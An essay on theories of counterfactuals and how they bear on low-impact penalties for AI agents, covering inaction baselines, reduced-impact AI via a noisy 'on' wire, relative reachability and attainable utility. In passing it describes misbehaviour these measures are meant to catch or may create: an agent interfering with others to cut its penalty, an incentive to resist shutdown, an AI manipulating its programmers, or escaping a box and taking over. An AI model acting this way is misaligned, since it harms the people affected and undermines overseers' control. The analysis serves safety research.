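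Halpern's example amounts to three lamps in a ring. Each lamp is on exactly when the lamp before it is on and the lamp after it is off. At the start all three are off. If we switch on lamp 1, lamp 2 comes on and lamp 3 stays off. If we switch on lamp 2, lamp 3 comes on and lamp 1 stays off. If we switch on lamp 3, lamp 1 comes on and lamp 2 stays off.

Suppose that some ordering of worlds produced these results, and consider the closest world where at least one lamp is on. If lamp 1 is on there, no world with lamp 1 on can be closer, so this is a closest lamp-1 world, and lamp 2 is on and lamp 3 is off. But since lamp 2 is on, it is also a closest lamp-2 world, so lamp 3 must be on, which is a contradiction. Starting with lamp 2 or lamp 3 leads to the same contradiction. Galles and Pearl had set aside one of Lewis's axioms as irrelevant because it concerns antecedents with "or", which their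 models don't contain. The proof about the lamps relies on such an antecedent, "at least one lamp is on", even though neither its premises nor its conclusion has one.

Halpern doesn't think these looped models matter much. He knows of no interesting real situation that requires one, and he suspects the models people use in practice will fit Lewis's framework. Pressure and volume, for instance, depend on each other, but a model can often avoid the loop by using separate variables for each moment.

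### Causal reasoning without interventions

Other researchers have asked how much causal reasoning can be done with closeness and without interventions. *Structural Equations and Beyond* (2013) turns Lewis's priorities into two precise conditions. Under those conditions, causal models that also represent what is normal are a special case of counterfactual models. Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, go further and define an actual cause without interventions. Their definition agrees with a standard one by Halpern that uses interventions.

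Each possible state is described by its facts and a list of causal rules. State A is at least as similar to the actual state as state B if A keeps every actual rule that B keeps and changes no fact that B leaves unchanged. A small miracle is a minimal change to the list of rules.

Their video-game example shows the drawback of this. Pressing key 3 makes a character jump, but right now nobody is pressing a key and the character is standing still. To work out what would happen if the player pressed key 3, we can keep the rule and have the character jump, or keep the character still and drop the rule. Neither state is more similar to the actual one, so the character only *might* jump. To get "would", we have to add to the antecedent that the rule stays in force.

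Applying the same definition to the vase example gives the same result. If the agent had done nothing, the vase might have broken, the rule about falling vases might no longer have held, or the belt might have stopped. We can conclude that the vase would have broken only if we also assume that the belt keeps running and the rule still holds. An intervention in a causal model keeps both of these fixed automatically, so we don't have to add them.

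Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, give a definition of cause that works with any account of counterfactuals. Roughly, A is a cause of B if both are true and, for some other truth C, B would have been false if A had been false while C still held. A must also contain nothing superfluous. Because any account can be used, the definition can allow backtracking, and anyone who wants to prevent it can include the background conditions in C.

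One of their cases shows where closeness can do something that an intervention can't. Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a 100-digit code. He runs away, and the bomb explodes. Under the standard definition, which uses interventions, his running away caused the explosion because he could have prevented it by entering the right code instead. Under a version of Halpern and Pass's definition that restricts C to simple facts, the answer depends on what Bob would have entered in the closest world where he stays. If he didn't know the code, running away was not a cause. They find that more reasonable for a 100-digit code, but they think the standard answer is arguably better for a one-digit code.

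An intervention must set a variable to a definite value, but "If Bob had not run away" doesn't specify what Bob does instead. An impact penalty avoids this problem by specifying the no-op as the agent's alternative action.

### Antecedents with "or"

Pearl's procedure has no rule for an antecedent such as "if the agent had gone left or right", because replacing an equation with "left or right" would leave the model without a unique solution. *Interventionist counterfactuals* (Briggs, 2012) extended the procedure to cover such antecedents. According to Halpern and Pass, its rule is that "if A or B, then C" holds when C would follow from A alone, from B alone, and from both together. They see no clear reason to accept this rule, and Briggs concedes that the rule supports a principle most authors reject.

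Imaging also gives an answer, but Pearl warns against relying on it. In his example, some diners have had a terrible meal at restaurant 1 and wish they had asked their taxi driver to take them to either of the other two restaurants in town. Overall, drivers take 80 per cent of customers to restaurant 1 and 10 per cent to each of the others. Keeping those proportions gives restaurants 2 and 3 an equal chance. But suppose that one driver in ten takes everybody to restaurant 3, while the rest go to restaurant 1 eight times in nine and restaurant 2 otherwise. If each driver avoids restaurant 1, nine customers in ten end up at restaurant 2. We can't tell from the overall figures which answer is right. Causal models give no answer here, and Pearl regards that as a useful warning.

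Briggs's extension has trouble with nested counterfactuals too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Briggs's example of a captain who decides whether to order an execution. Suppose he gives the order, the soldier fires, and the prisoner dies. If an intervention makes the soldier fire, his action no longer depends on the captain's order. It is therefore true that if the soldier had fired, the prisoner would have died even if the captain had given no order. Since the soldier did fire, it follows by *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "if A, then C" and A to C, that the prisoner would have died without an order, which is false. *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* considers giving up the standard reading of counterfactuals as claims about the nearest worlds to accommodate such cases.

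### Who chooses the equations?

The answer from the three steps depends on the model, so a bad model can give a wrong answer. If the designer of the vase model had left out the belt and written Break = 1 − Take, the model would imply that the vase breaks whenever the agent does nothing, even on a day when the belt has jammed. Gallow (2021) gives a more extreme example in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*. A model with one variable for whether Gallow cut his toenails on 8 November 2016, another for whether Donald Trump won the election, and an equation that links them implies that Trump would have lost if Gallow had not cut his toenails.

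Gallow tests whether a model is correct by varying the values on the right-hand side of an equation and checking that the equation still holds in all the worlds that are "not too different" from ours. To decide which worlds those are, he relies on ordinary judgements of how similar they are to ours at the time of the antecedent. His test therefore still uses closeness, but to choose the model rather than the counterfactual world.

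Testing a causal model by experiment also raises a problem, because a failed prediction can be blamed on the intervention. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) illustrate this with a dialogue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* Sofia is sure that a quantity A causes a quantity B, and predicts that setting B to 5 won't change A. Omar does something that sets B to 5, and A changes. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries other methods until A stays the same, and she says she was right, though by her standard no experiment could have counted against her.

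Someone therefore has to decide in advance which real actions count as which interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that no way of deciding can meet four attractive requirements without becoming circular like Sofia's. They describe several non-circular alternatives, each of which gives up at least one requirement. The problem could easily arise in the belt room. Suppose a designer tests the vase model by cutting the agent's power, and the vase survives because the belt was on the same circuit. We could say either that the model was wrong or that the designer also intervened on the belt.

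### Gallow's puzzle

Gallow's main concern is whether we can keep both the past and the laws while supposing that the present is different. Suppose that the laws are deterministic, that nothing ever breaks them, and that you choose option *a*. Each of these claims is plausible:

- If you hadn't chosen *a*, there would have been no miracle.
- If you hadn't chosen *a*, the universe would have begun in the same way.
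- If you hadn't chosen *a*, something that is actually true would have been false.
- If two things would have been the case, then so would anything that they jointly guarantee.

They can't all be true, because the same beginning and unbroken laws together guarantee your choice of *a*. Lewis accepts the miracle, while others, such as Cian Dorr, accept a different beginning.

Gallow uses a pair of bets to show what is wrong with Lewis's choice. In the example, you are certain that there are no miracles. Bet *a* pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet *b* pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. You should obviously take *a*. But causal decision theory recommends the option that would bring about the best outcome, and on Lewis's account of counterfactuals that is *b*. If you are going to take *a* and win $10, then taking *b* would have involved a miracle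 and won you $11. If you are going to take *b* and win $1, then taking *a* would have involved a miracle and won you nothing. A parallel bet on how the universe began raises the same problem for Dorr.

Gallow rejects the last of the four claims. In one causal model, your choice has no influence on whether there is a miracle, so changing the choice leaves the laws unbroken. In another, your choice has no influence on how the universe began. We can't merge the two models, because the variables in a correct model must be able to take every combination of values, and no possible world has the same beginning, unbroken laws and a different choice.

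The blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* discusses why the choice and the miracle should count as independent. If the closest worlds where you choose differently all contain a miracle, as Lewis held, then the miracle seems to depend on the choice. Gallow replies that we must also consider nearby worlds where you make the *same* choice in a slightly different way. On Lewis's view, some of those worlds also contain miracles, while the actual world doesn't, so the choice doesn't settle whether there is a miracle. This reply requires Gallow to drop, when testing models, the rule that if the antecedent is already true, only the actual world is close enough to count.

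His account also doesn't cover "If you hadn't chosen *a*, either the laws or the beginning would have been different." He admits that this seems undeniable as an English sentence, but he doesn't count it as a causal counterfactual.

The vase model avoids the puzzle because it has no variable for whether the agent's program runs without a fault. If it had one, it would be impossible for the program to call for a rescue and run without a fault while the agent does nothing. Leaving the variable out is harmless for a penalty as long as the program affects the room only through the agent's actions.

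### A baseline without a distance

Rerunning a simulator to get a do-nothing baseline closely matches Lewis's Analysis 1, and it also follows Pearl's steps, though he was not writing about impact penalties. The designer reads the background conditions from the saved state and any recorded random inputs instead of inferring them. The no-op is the intervention, and the rerun is the prediction. Each state depends only on earlier ones, so the model is recursive, and by Halpern's theorem some closeness ordering would pick out the same baseline. The designer never has to write that ordering down. An agent outside a simulator has to learn the equations and infer the background conditions, and mistakes in either will end up in its baseline.

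With a good causal model, then, we can select the counterfactual outcome without using similarity, but we still need similarity to measure how far that outcome is from the actual one. In the vase model, Break is 1 in the baseline and 0 in the actual outcome, and the equations don't specify how large that difference is. Counting the variables whose values differ doesn't solve the problem, because the count depends on which variables we include. In the table above, two differ, Take and Break. If we add variables for shards on the floor, a crash and a blocked drain, each of which depends on Break, the count rises to five, although we are describing the same room.

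Galles and Pearl, as Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues describe them, treat two worlds as more similar when fewer local interventions are needed to turn one into the other, however many facts change. That makes sense for selecting worlds, but it would be useless for measuring deviation, because for a single action the baseline is always one intervention away from what happened. An agent that moved a vase would get the same penalty as an agent that burned the house down.

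## What counts as the agent doing nothing?

In the vase model, "the agent did nothing" means Take = 0. That is definite enough for an intervention because the agent has only two options. A real machine can fail to act in many ways. Perhaps nobody built it, nobody switched it on, it stood idle, or it carried on with some harmless routine. The vase may break in all of these cases, but other things will differ, such as whether an engineer comes to investigate. A designer who wants a do-nothing baseline has to choose one of these cases, and so decide what the antecedent of the counterfactual means.

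### The starting state

The simplest option is to record the state of the environment when the agent starts and penalise any later difference from it. This requires no counterfactual, and it works when only the agent changes the environment, because doing nothing would then have left the environment in its starting state.

Most environments also change by themselves. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant, called Sushi, to show the problem this causes. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person at the end of the belt eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there without disturbing the sushi, or by an equally short route on which it moves through the sushi's square and pushes the dish off the belt.

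If the penalty compares the current state with the starting state, it counts a person eating a dish of sushi as an irreversible loss, even though the agent did not cause it. The agent can therefore lower its penalty by taking the food away from the person, which is a case of interference. The agent earns the same reward whether or not it takes the food, so even a small penalty can decide what it does.

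Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 300, and reported the best result, averaged over 20 runs. They scaled the scores so that the best possible behaviour scored 1 and taking the sushi scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it usually left the sushi alone. With the starting-state baseline and either of two deviation measures that track what the agent can still reach or achieve, the agent scored 0. With the inaction baseline and the same measures, it scored close to 1, because the person also eats the sushi in the do-nothing world and so the meal no longer counts as a change.

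One starting-state penalty avoided interference in Sushi, but only because it had no influence on the agent's choice of route. Its deviation measure depends on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. In Sushi the agent can never get back to the starting state, so the penalty stays at its maximum whichever route it takes.

The starting state is an earlier stage of the actual world, not of a world where the agent did nothing, so it can't separate the agent's effects from everyone else's. Vika (2020), the online name of Victoria Krakovna, describes that separation as the baseline's main purpose in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. In the comments, fellow researcher Alex Turner discusses comparing each outcome with the agent's current state instead. He likes the idea but warns that it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid being shut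 down. The agent is running now and could stay running, so letting someone switch it off would count as a very large change.

### An AI that nobody switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to compare the actual world with one where the AI never comes on. They measure impact by how much the probabilities of various futures differ depending on whether the AI is turned on. This requires some chance that the AI stays off, but people who build an AI will almost certainly want to use it.

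Their solution, which they wrote up in 2015 and posted in 2017, is to send the "on" signal down a wire that passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting the signal. They call the event that the signal gets through X, and the event that it fails not-X. The AI should act so that the world given X is much like the world given not-X. The failure can be as rare as the designers like, because the probability of a future *given* not-X doesn't depend on how probable not-X is.

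The 2012 online post *The mathematics of reduced impact* contains an earlier version. One AI writes the source code for a second AI and sends it down a wire, where a random event may erase it. The vague question "What if the second AI had not been created?" becomes "What if the code had been erased?" The first AI still needs a good enough model of the world to locate that event.

The noise has another advantage, which Armstrong and Levinstein don't discuss. Suppose there were no wire, and we conditioned on the AI being off. Suppose the chance of a financial crash is 1 per cent, and the company would cancel the project nine times in ten after a crash and one time in a thousand otherwise. Given that the AI is off, the probability of a crash is about 90 per cent. The baseline would be a world in economic trouble, and the AI could make the actual world more like the baseline by causing a crash.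 A random failure in a gas is not evidence about the economy, so given not-X the probability of a crash is still 1 per cent.

In Pearl's terms, not-X is the value of an exogenous variable that is independent of the other background conditions. Conditioning on such a variable gives the same probabilities as setting it by an intervention. So if the wire is truly random, using conditional probabilities makes little difference, although Armstrong and Levinstein concede that counterfactual suppositions might work better.

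One of their footnotes raises a more serious problem. If the signal failed, people would probably try again. The penalty would then compare an AI taking over the world with the same AI taking over an hour later, so it might be very small. Using counterfactuals instead of probabilities would not help, because it may be true that people would have tried again if the signal had failed.

The online post *humans get different counterfactuals*, cited in the footnote, adds a second worry. People who had just seen an almost impossible event might decide that all their models of the world were wrong and start behaving strangely. The post proposes adding a barrier before the gas that blocks the signal one time in a hundred, with no way for people to tell which of the two has failed. If the gas fails one time in a million, the new barrier is about ten thousand times likelier to be the cause. People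 who find the AI off will therefore assume that the ordinary one-in-a-hundred failure has occurred. They can plan for that in advance, for instance by committing not to try again straight away. The AI still uses the failure of the gas as its baseline, but people in that world now behave sensibly. All this depends on their keeping the commitment while an expensive machine sits idle.

The failure of the wire resembles Lewis's small miracle, although Armstrong and Levinstein don't make the comparison. A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain in Lewis's world w1, and a little gas blocks a signal in the not-X world. Each is a small, local event that makes the antecedent true without visibly changing the past, and the rest of history follows the laws.

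But the gas, unlike a miracle, obeys the actual laws. If those laws are deterministic, a world where the gas blocks the signal must differ from ours at every earlier moment, as w2 does, even if the differences are too small to see. Lewis wanted an exactly matching past. Armstrong and Levinstein don't need one because they compare probabilities over many worlds, and the exact positions of the molecules don't matter to them.

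People also know the probability that the wire will fail, which is why a failure might shock them. Lewis can posit a miracle in any sequence of events after the fact, but the wire has to be installed before the AI is turned on, so this method can't define what counts as doing nothing for a machine that started without a wire.

### Switched on but idle

For their inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues used an agent that is present but takes the no-op action at every step. In their simulations this is equivalent to an agent that is off, since nothing in the rooms reacts to whether the agent is running. But people do react to whether an AI is running. Naiff and Goel suggest that for an AI that produces text, doing nothing could mean outputting an empty string. Someone who asked such an AI for a cancer treatment and got an empty string, for example, would probably report a fault.

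These reactions become part of the baseline, so in Arbital's example, an AI might alter its programmers' minds to make them do whatever they would have done if it had received its task and then taken no action.

Armstrong and Levinstein tried to make people react the same way in both worlds by sealing the AI in a box, so that no one could see whether it was on. They relied on the penalty to restrain what the AI did. They worried that even news that an AI had done something might spread and affect economic policy or the whole future of AI development. The AI could then only do nothing or have a large impact, so no weight on the penalty would make it both safe and useful. A commenter on the post *domesticating reduced impact ais* suggests that the AI instead use a world in which a resistor, a simple electrical component, has taken its place as the comparison.

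The comparison also depends on what else is in the box. If the AI sends a coherent message, anyone who reads it can tell that the AI is on. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore consider adding a chatbot, or even a human, that writes a message whenever the AI is off, so that a coherent message no longer shows whether the AI is on. But the AI then has the least impact if it imitates the chatbot perfectly, which makes it no more useful than the chatbot.

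To get useful work out of the AI, they make the antecedent more specific. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device picks one if the AI is off. A year later, the owners announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others. The penalty compares only worlds where the owners announce that it did. With the AI off, the chance of this is one in a thousand. The baseline is therefore a world where the AI was off and the random device happened to pick the best stock. The owners' success is the same in both worlds, so it adds nothing to the penalty. An AI that also escaped from its box would still incur a penalty. But the penalty doesn't cover harm caused by the advice itself if the same advice from the random device would have done the same harm.

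"Doing nothing" can also mean following a default *policy*, or rule for selecting actions. In Arbital's formal version, the designer chooses any policy and treats its result as the result of doing nothing. The penalty for another policy is proportional to the expected distance between the two policies' outcomes. The designer can therefore choose a trusted default for tasks where stopping would be dangerous. A car that takes no action on a winding road will crash, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest using "following the road" as the baseline, though they say such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task. Turner suggests training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen and comparing the agent's actions with it.

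Another commenter on Vika's post asked whether the baseline of an impact penalty should itself be evaluated, since doing nothing is sometimes right but can also kill a pedestrian. Vika replied that the baseline represents what happens by default, and that specifying what should happen usually requires people to provide information about each environment. Impact penalties are meant to reduce the need for that information. A designer who chooses a more active default policy has to make more decisions about good conduct in advance.

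### Rome or Baghdad

Lewis argued against Stalnaker's requirement of a single closest world with the example of two composers, the French Bizet and the Italian Verdi. If they had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, and nothing seems to favour either possibility. Lewis therefore treats the French and Italian worlds as equally close, and rejects both the claim that the composers would have been French and the claim that they would have been Italian. Stalnaker later allowed the selection function to be arbitrary in such cases, which makes both claims indeterminate.

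Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), argues that Lewis's account has a similar problem when there is no tie. He asked people about the sentence "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy", and nearly everyone said it was false. But suppose Rome is easier for us to get to, so that the closest world where we are in either city is one where we are in Rome. Stalnaker and Lewis then both have to call the sentence true, because their accounts consider only the closest worlds and so ignore Baghdad.

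We seem to judge the sentence by testing each city separately. Many philosophers, including Briggs, accept a rule called *simplification of disjunctive antecedents*: if C would be true if A or B were, then C would be true if A were, and C would be true if B were. A well-known counterexample is "If Spain had joined the Axis or the Allies, it would have joined the Axis." This may well be true, but together with the rule it implies that if Spain had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Axis. Hájek answers that a counterfactual presupposes that its antecedent was a live possibility. The sentence about Spain rules out its joining the Allies, so the rule shouldn't apply. In any case, his argument depends only on the judgement that the sentence about Rome and Baghdad is false.

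Hájek got a similar result without the word "or". He asked people whether we would be in Italy if we were in a great ancient city on a river whose name starts with "Ti". Rome is on the Tiber and Baghdad is on the Tigris, and most people rejected the claim.

"The agent did nothing" seems unspecific in the same way, although Hájek doesn't discuss artificial agents. It covers a robot that is off, one that is on but motionless, and one that follows a harmless routine, even though it contains no "or". For Lewis, whether the counterfactual is true depends on whichever of these is closest to what actually happened. If Hájek is right, the consequent must hold in every case that was a live possibility. "The vase would have broken" may pass this test, but "nobody would have called an engineer" probably won't.

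For a penalty, the choice can change what the agent does. Imagine a warehouse robot that starts the night in an aisle, with a crate to deliver. If nobody switches it on, the manager calls in a worker, who pushes the robot aside and delivers the crate. If it is on but motionless, the manager assumes that it is working, so the crate stays where it is and the robot blocks the aisle. Its default routine is to go to its dock and wait. Suppose the deviation measure counts differences in three features: whether the crate has arrived, whether the aisle is blocked and whether a worker has come in. The penalties for two things the robot might do are:

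| Baseline | Deliver the crate, then dock | Dock without delivering |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is off | 1 | 2 |
| Robot is on but motionless | 2 | 1 |
| Robot docks and waits | 1 | 0 |

The choice of baseline changes which option has the lower penalty. Delivering the crate has the lower penalty if the baseline is a robot that is off, and the higher penalty with either of the other baselines. If changing the baseline only raised every penalty by the same amount, the robot would still make the same choice.

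We could follow Hájek's stricter reading and require low impact compared with every way of doing nothing, by using the largest number in each column. The largest number is 2 in both columns, so this penalty doesn't favour either option. We could also take an average, weighted by how likely each way of doing nothing is, which would be closer to Hájek's own proposal to replace similarity with conditional chances. Suppose that when the robot does nothing, it is off 80 per cent of the time, and each of the other two cases accounts for 10 per cent. The average penalty is then 1.1 for delivering and 1.7 for not delivering. If the robot is instead motionless 80 per cent of the time, and the other two cases account for 10 per cent each, the averages are 1.8 and 1.0. The penalty would depend on whether this model of robot more often stays off or freezes, which is unrelated to its effect on the warehouse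 tonight.

It seems better for the designer to specify one way of doing nothing. The no-op in a simulation and the blocked signal in Armstrong and Levinstein's wire are both examples. A theory of counterfactuals can then help work out what would have happened, but it can't determine which of the three baselines the designer should specify.

### Is any baseline natural?

Two researchers discussed online whether some baseline might still be the natural one, using ordinary traffic as a test. A stepwise inaction baseline, which replaces only an agent's latest action, measures other drivers' impact on you against what would happen if they suddenly stopped doing anything. Cars would crash everywhere, so the other drivers have an enormous impact on you just by continuing to steer. Suppose the baseline is instead that they never left their garages. You could drive down an empty road at 120 miles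 an hour, so they affect you just by being on the road. People would not ordinarily give either answer.

The researcher who raised these cases suggested comparing what drivers do with what you *expected* them to do. By this measure, normal driving has almost no impact, and passing out at the wheel has a lot. The other researcher objected that this is still a counterfactual, about how things would have gone if they had gone as expected. It would also require a lot of information from people, who may not have one settled expectation. For example, someone can be surprised by a friend's behaviour and also feel they should have seen it coming.

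The first researcher agreed that there was no clear way to turn expectations into code, and had offered them only to explain when people *feel* that something has affected them. This researcher thought there might be no natural baseline, since every baseline is a counterfactual and counterfactuals are hard. In reinforcement learning, the start of an *episode* (a single run of the task) is at least an obvious point from which to imagine the agent doing nothing, but the starting point is much less obvious for a driver who has been on the road for years.

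## How is the distance between two outcomes measured?

Even if the designer has chosen what counts as doing nothing and knows what outcome it would have led to, calculating the penalty still requires a number for how far the actual outcome is from that one.

An exact comparison of two outcomes would be useless. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that everything an AI does or fails to do rearranges particles, and that the effect grows with time. A deviation measure therefore has to ignore nearly all differences, such as the US president's atoms ending up slightly to the left of where they would have been, and register the few that matter, such as the AI having escaped and killed everyone.

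Lewis gave great importance to exact match and little or none to approximate similarity when selecting the closest world. Impact measures must do almost the opposite outside a small simulation, because the two outcomes never match exactly and can only be compared by approximate similarity.

Naiff and Goel argue that a measure of impact has to reflect what people care about and can't be based on physics alone. Suppose the measure tracks big objects such as mountains and planets. An AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably shift the planets' orbits in a billion years. Compared with that amount of displaced mass, killing every human would be a trivial change.

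### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein's main proposal is *coarse-graining*, which means sorting possible worlds into cells and treating all the worlds in a cell as the same. The designer picks millions or billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds belong to the same cell if they agree on all of these variables. If V is a cell and X is the event that the AI comes on, the penalty is

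R = the largest value, over all cells V, of |P(V given X) − P(V given not-X)|.

Suppose the only variable is whether the Shanghai exchange closes higher next year, and the chance of that is 60 per cent if the AI is off and 63 per cent if it is on. Then R is 0.03. If the AI would instead seize the exchange and shut it down, the chance of a higher close with the AI on falls to zero and R is 0.6.

The variables are there to detect an AI's impact, so they don't have to be things anyone cares about. The brightness of the South Pole is suitable as long as an AI that was taking over the world would disturb it. The definitions can therefore be crude. The "closing numbers" could be whatever signal comes down a particular wire, even in worlds with no stock exchange. But the designer must leave out anything that directly reveals whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. Armstrong and Levinstein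 also accept that an AI already in control of the world could set every variable to any value, so the variables have to detect a takeover before that point.

Using only the largest difference can understate the AI's effect when there are many cells. Suppose that with the AI off, the future is equally likely to fall into any of a thousand cells, and with the AI on, any of a thousand other cells. The two futures have nothing in common, but R is only 0.001 because no cell's probability changes by more than that. With billions of variables, R could be far smaller. Adding up the differences and halving the total would give 1, the highest possible value. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of their maximum could work as well.

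Statisticians usually compare two probability distributions, P and Q, with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D(P‖Q) = the sum, over all outcomes w, of P(w) · log(P(w) / Q(w)).

This divergence is infinite if P gives some probability to an outcome that Q rules out. Let P be the distribution given that the AI is off, and Q the distribution given that it is on. P gives probability 1 to the AI's being off, and Q gives it probability 0, so the divergence is infinite even if the AI is turned on and does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest looking at other divergences that have an upper limit, but leave open whether any of them would work. Coarse-graining removes the immediate cause of the problem, because none of the variables records whether the AI is on. But the divergence would still be infinite if even one cell were possible only with the AI off.

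They also sketch two measures of how informative it is to learn that the AI is on. One takes a large set of *utility functions*, each of which scores worlds by how well they satisfy some goal, and finds the largest difference that the AI's being on makes to any expected score. The other is based on the idea that if no trace remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little impact. An ideal reasoner receives a growing random sample of facts about the world fifty years from now, and the measure is the proportion of facts the reasoner needs before the evidence favours "on" over "off", or the reverse, by more than ten to one. A tiny sample would be enough to detect an AI that had remade the world. Because the proportion is higher when the AI has less impact, a designer would have to reverse it before subtracting it as a penalty, which the published formula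 does not do.

### Can the agent get back?

Krakovna and colleagues wanted measures that a program could calculate in a small simulated room. They compare what the agent can still do from the actual state with what it could have done from the baseline. They define how reachable state y is from state x as

Reach(x; y) = the expected value of γ^N under the best policy for getting from x to y,

where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a state 10 steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and one 100 steps away about 0.37. If γ is exactly 1, the number of steps makes no difference, and reachability is just the probability of ever getting there.

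Their simplest deviation measure is *unreachability*:

d(state; baseline) = 1 − Reach(state; baseline).

Without discounting, the agent receives no penalty for moving a chair that it could move back, and the full penalty for breaking a vase. With discounting, it also receives a small penalty for moving the chair. Unlike an ordinary distance, unreachability can differ between the two directions, because an agent can get from a whole vase to a broken one but not from a broken vase to a whole one.

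The trouble is that after one irreversible change, the penalty has nowhere left to go. The agent can't return to the baseline, so d is already 1, and further damage costs nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore introduced *relative reachability*, which looks at every state the agent might want to reach:

d(state; baseline) = (1/|S|) · the sum, over all states x, of max(Reach(baseline; x) − Reach(state; x), 0).

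S is the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states. The formula averages how much harder each state x has become to reach, counting a state as zero if it has become no harder to reach.

A room with three vases, which is not one of the experiments, illustrates the difference between the two measures. The agent can break a vase but can't mend one. A state is the set of vases still intact, so there are eight states. All three vases are intact in the baseline, and there is no discounting.

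From the baseline, the agent can reach all eight states, including its current one. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only the four states in which that vase is broken. It has lost four of the eight states, so relative reachability is 0.5. With two vases broken, it can reach two states and has lost six, which gives 0.75. With all three broken, it can reach only its current state, which gives 7/8, or 0.875.

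| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Extra cost of the last vase under relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

Relative reachability distinguishes one broken vase from three, but each further vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. The penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 1/2^k, however many vases the room holds. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first ten adds 0.999 to the penalty, and breaking the other ninety adds less than 0.001 in total.

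This can affect what the agent does. Suppose the penalty applies once, at the end, with a weight β of 3, and each vase the agent walks through saves it time worth 1 point. Breaking one vase earns 1 point but incurs a penalty of 1.5, so the agent would go around a single vase. Breaking all three earns 3 points and incurs a penalty of 2.625, so it would walk through all three.

Relative reachability can also never exceed 1, so the penalty at any one step is at most β, however much the agent has destroyed. Armstrong and Levinstein anticipated a problem of this kind and wanted to cap the task reward, so that the AI could not accept a large penalty in exchange for an even larger gain.

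In the causal model of the vase on the belt, the number of changed variables rose when we added variables for shards, a crash and a blocked drain, though we were still describing the same room. Relative reachability handles this better because, if shards appear exactly when a vase breaks, a variable for shards creates no new possible states and the penalty stays the same.

The formula also goes through the states one by one. A simpler measure would compare the agent's total control over its future, which researchers call *empowerment*. Krakovna and colleagues object that an agent could destroy one thing and add another without changing the total. In the sushi restaurant, for example, it could replace the dish on the belt with a vase. Relative reachability would still count every state the agent had lost.

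### The box in the corner

Krakovna and colleagues tested these measures in a room called Box, from an earlier set of safety tests. A box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and could later push it back. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each move.

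Unreachability gives both routes the maximum penalty, because even if the agent pushes the box right and then pushes it back, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and so doesn't fully restore the original state. The agent therefore takes the shorter route. Relative reachability penalizes pushing the box into the corner more, because the agent can then no longer reach any state in which the box is elsewhere.

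The results matched this reasoning. On a scale where the safe route scores 1 and the corner scores 0, an agent with no penalty scored 0, and so did an agent with the unreachability penalty, whichever baseline it used. With relative reachability, the agent scored close to 1.

The Box room shows that this kind of distance is very different from everyday resemblance. Moving a box one square may barely change how the room looks, yet prevent the agent from reaching most of the states it could reach before. Rearranging the furniture in a room makes it look very different, but the agent may still be able to reach all the same states.

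Exact relative reachability is hard to compute in large environments because it needs a value for every pair of states, so a room with a thousand states needs a million values. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a smaller set of representative states in larger environments. They also note that discounting accounts for the time it takes to reach a state but not for the reward lost in getting there. A state one step away counts as easy to reach even if taking that step would be disastrous.

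A later variant, the *future tasks* approach, treats each state as a task that somebody might set the agent next. In Naiff and Goel's version, each task contributes γ^max(n, m), where n is the number of steps the task would take from the actual state and m is the number from the baseline. Because the formula uses the larger number, the agent gets no credit for being able to finish a task sooner than it could have from the baseline. They describe this as equivalent to relative reachability in deterministic environments.

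### Attainable utility

Other things are worth preserving besides the ability to reach a state. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a list of *auxiliary rewards*, which are reward functions that the agent isn't asked to maximise and that the designer uses only to detect how much the agent's options have changed. For each one, the agent estimates its *attainable utility*, the most reward it could collect if it tried to maximise that function from now on.

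Let Q_i(s, a) be the attainable utility of auxiliary reward i if the agent takes action a in state s, and let ∅ be the no-op. Then

Penalty(s, a) = the sum, over all i, of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

Scale(s) = the sum, over all i, of Q_i(s, ∅),

and the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where R is the reward for the task and λ is the weight, called β in the earlier formula.

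Suppose one auxiliary reward gives points while a vase is whole and another gives points while the agent stands at a window. After a no-op, the agent could collect 10 points from the first and 8 from the second. If it walks through the vase instead, it could collect 0 and 9, since it is now nearer the window. The penalty is 10 + 1 = 11 and the scale is 10 + 8 = 18, so the agent loses (11/18)λ, or about 0.61λ.

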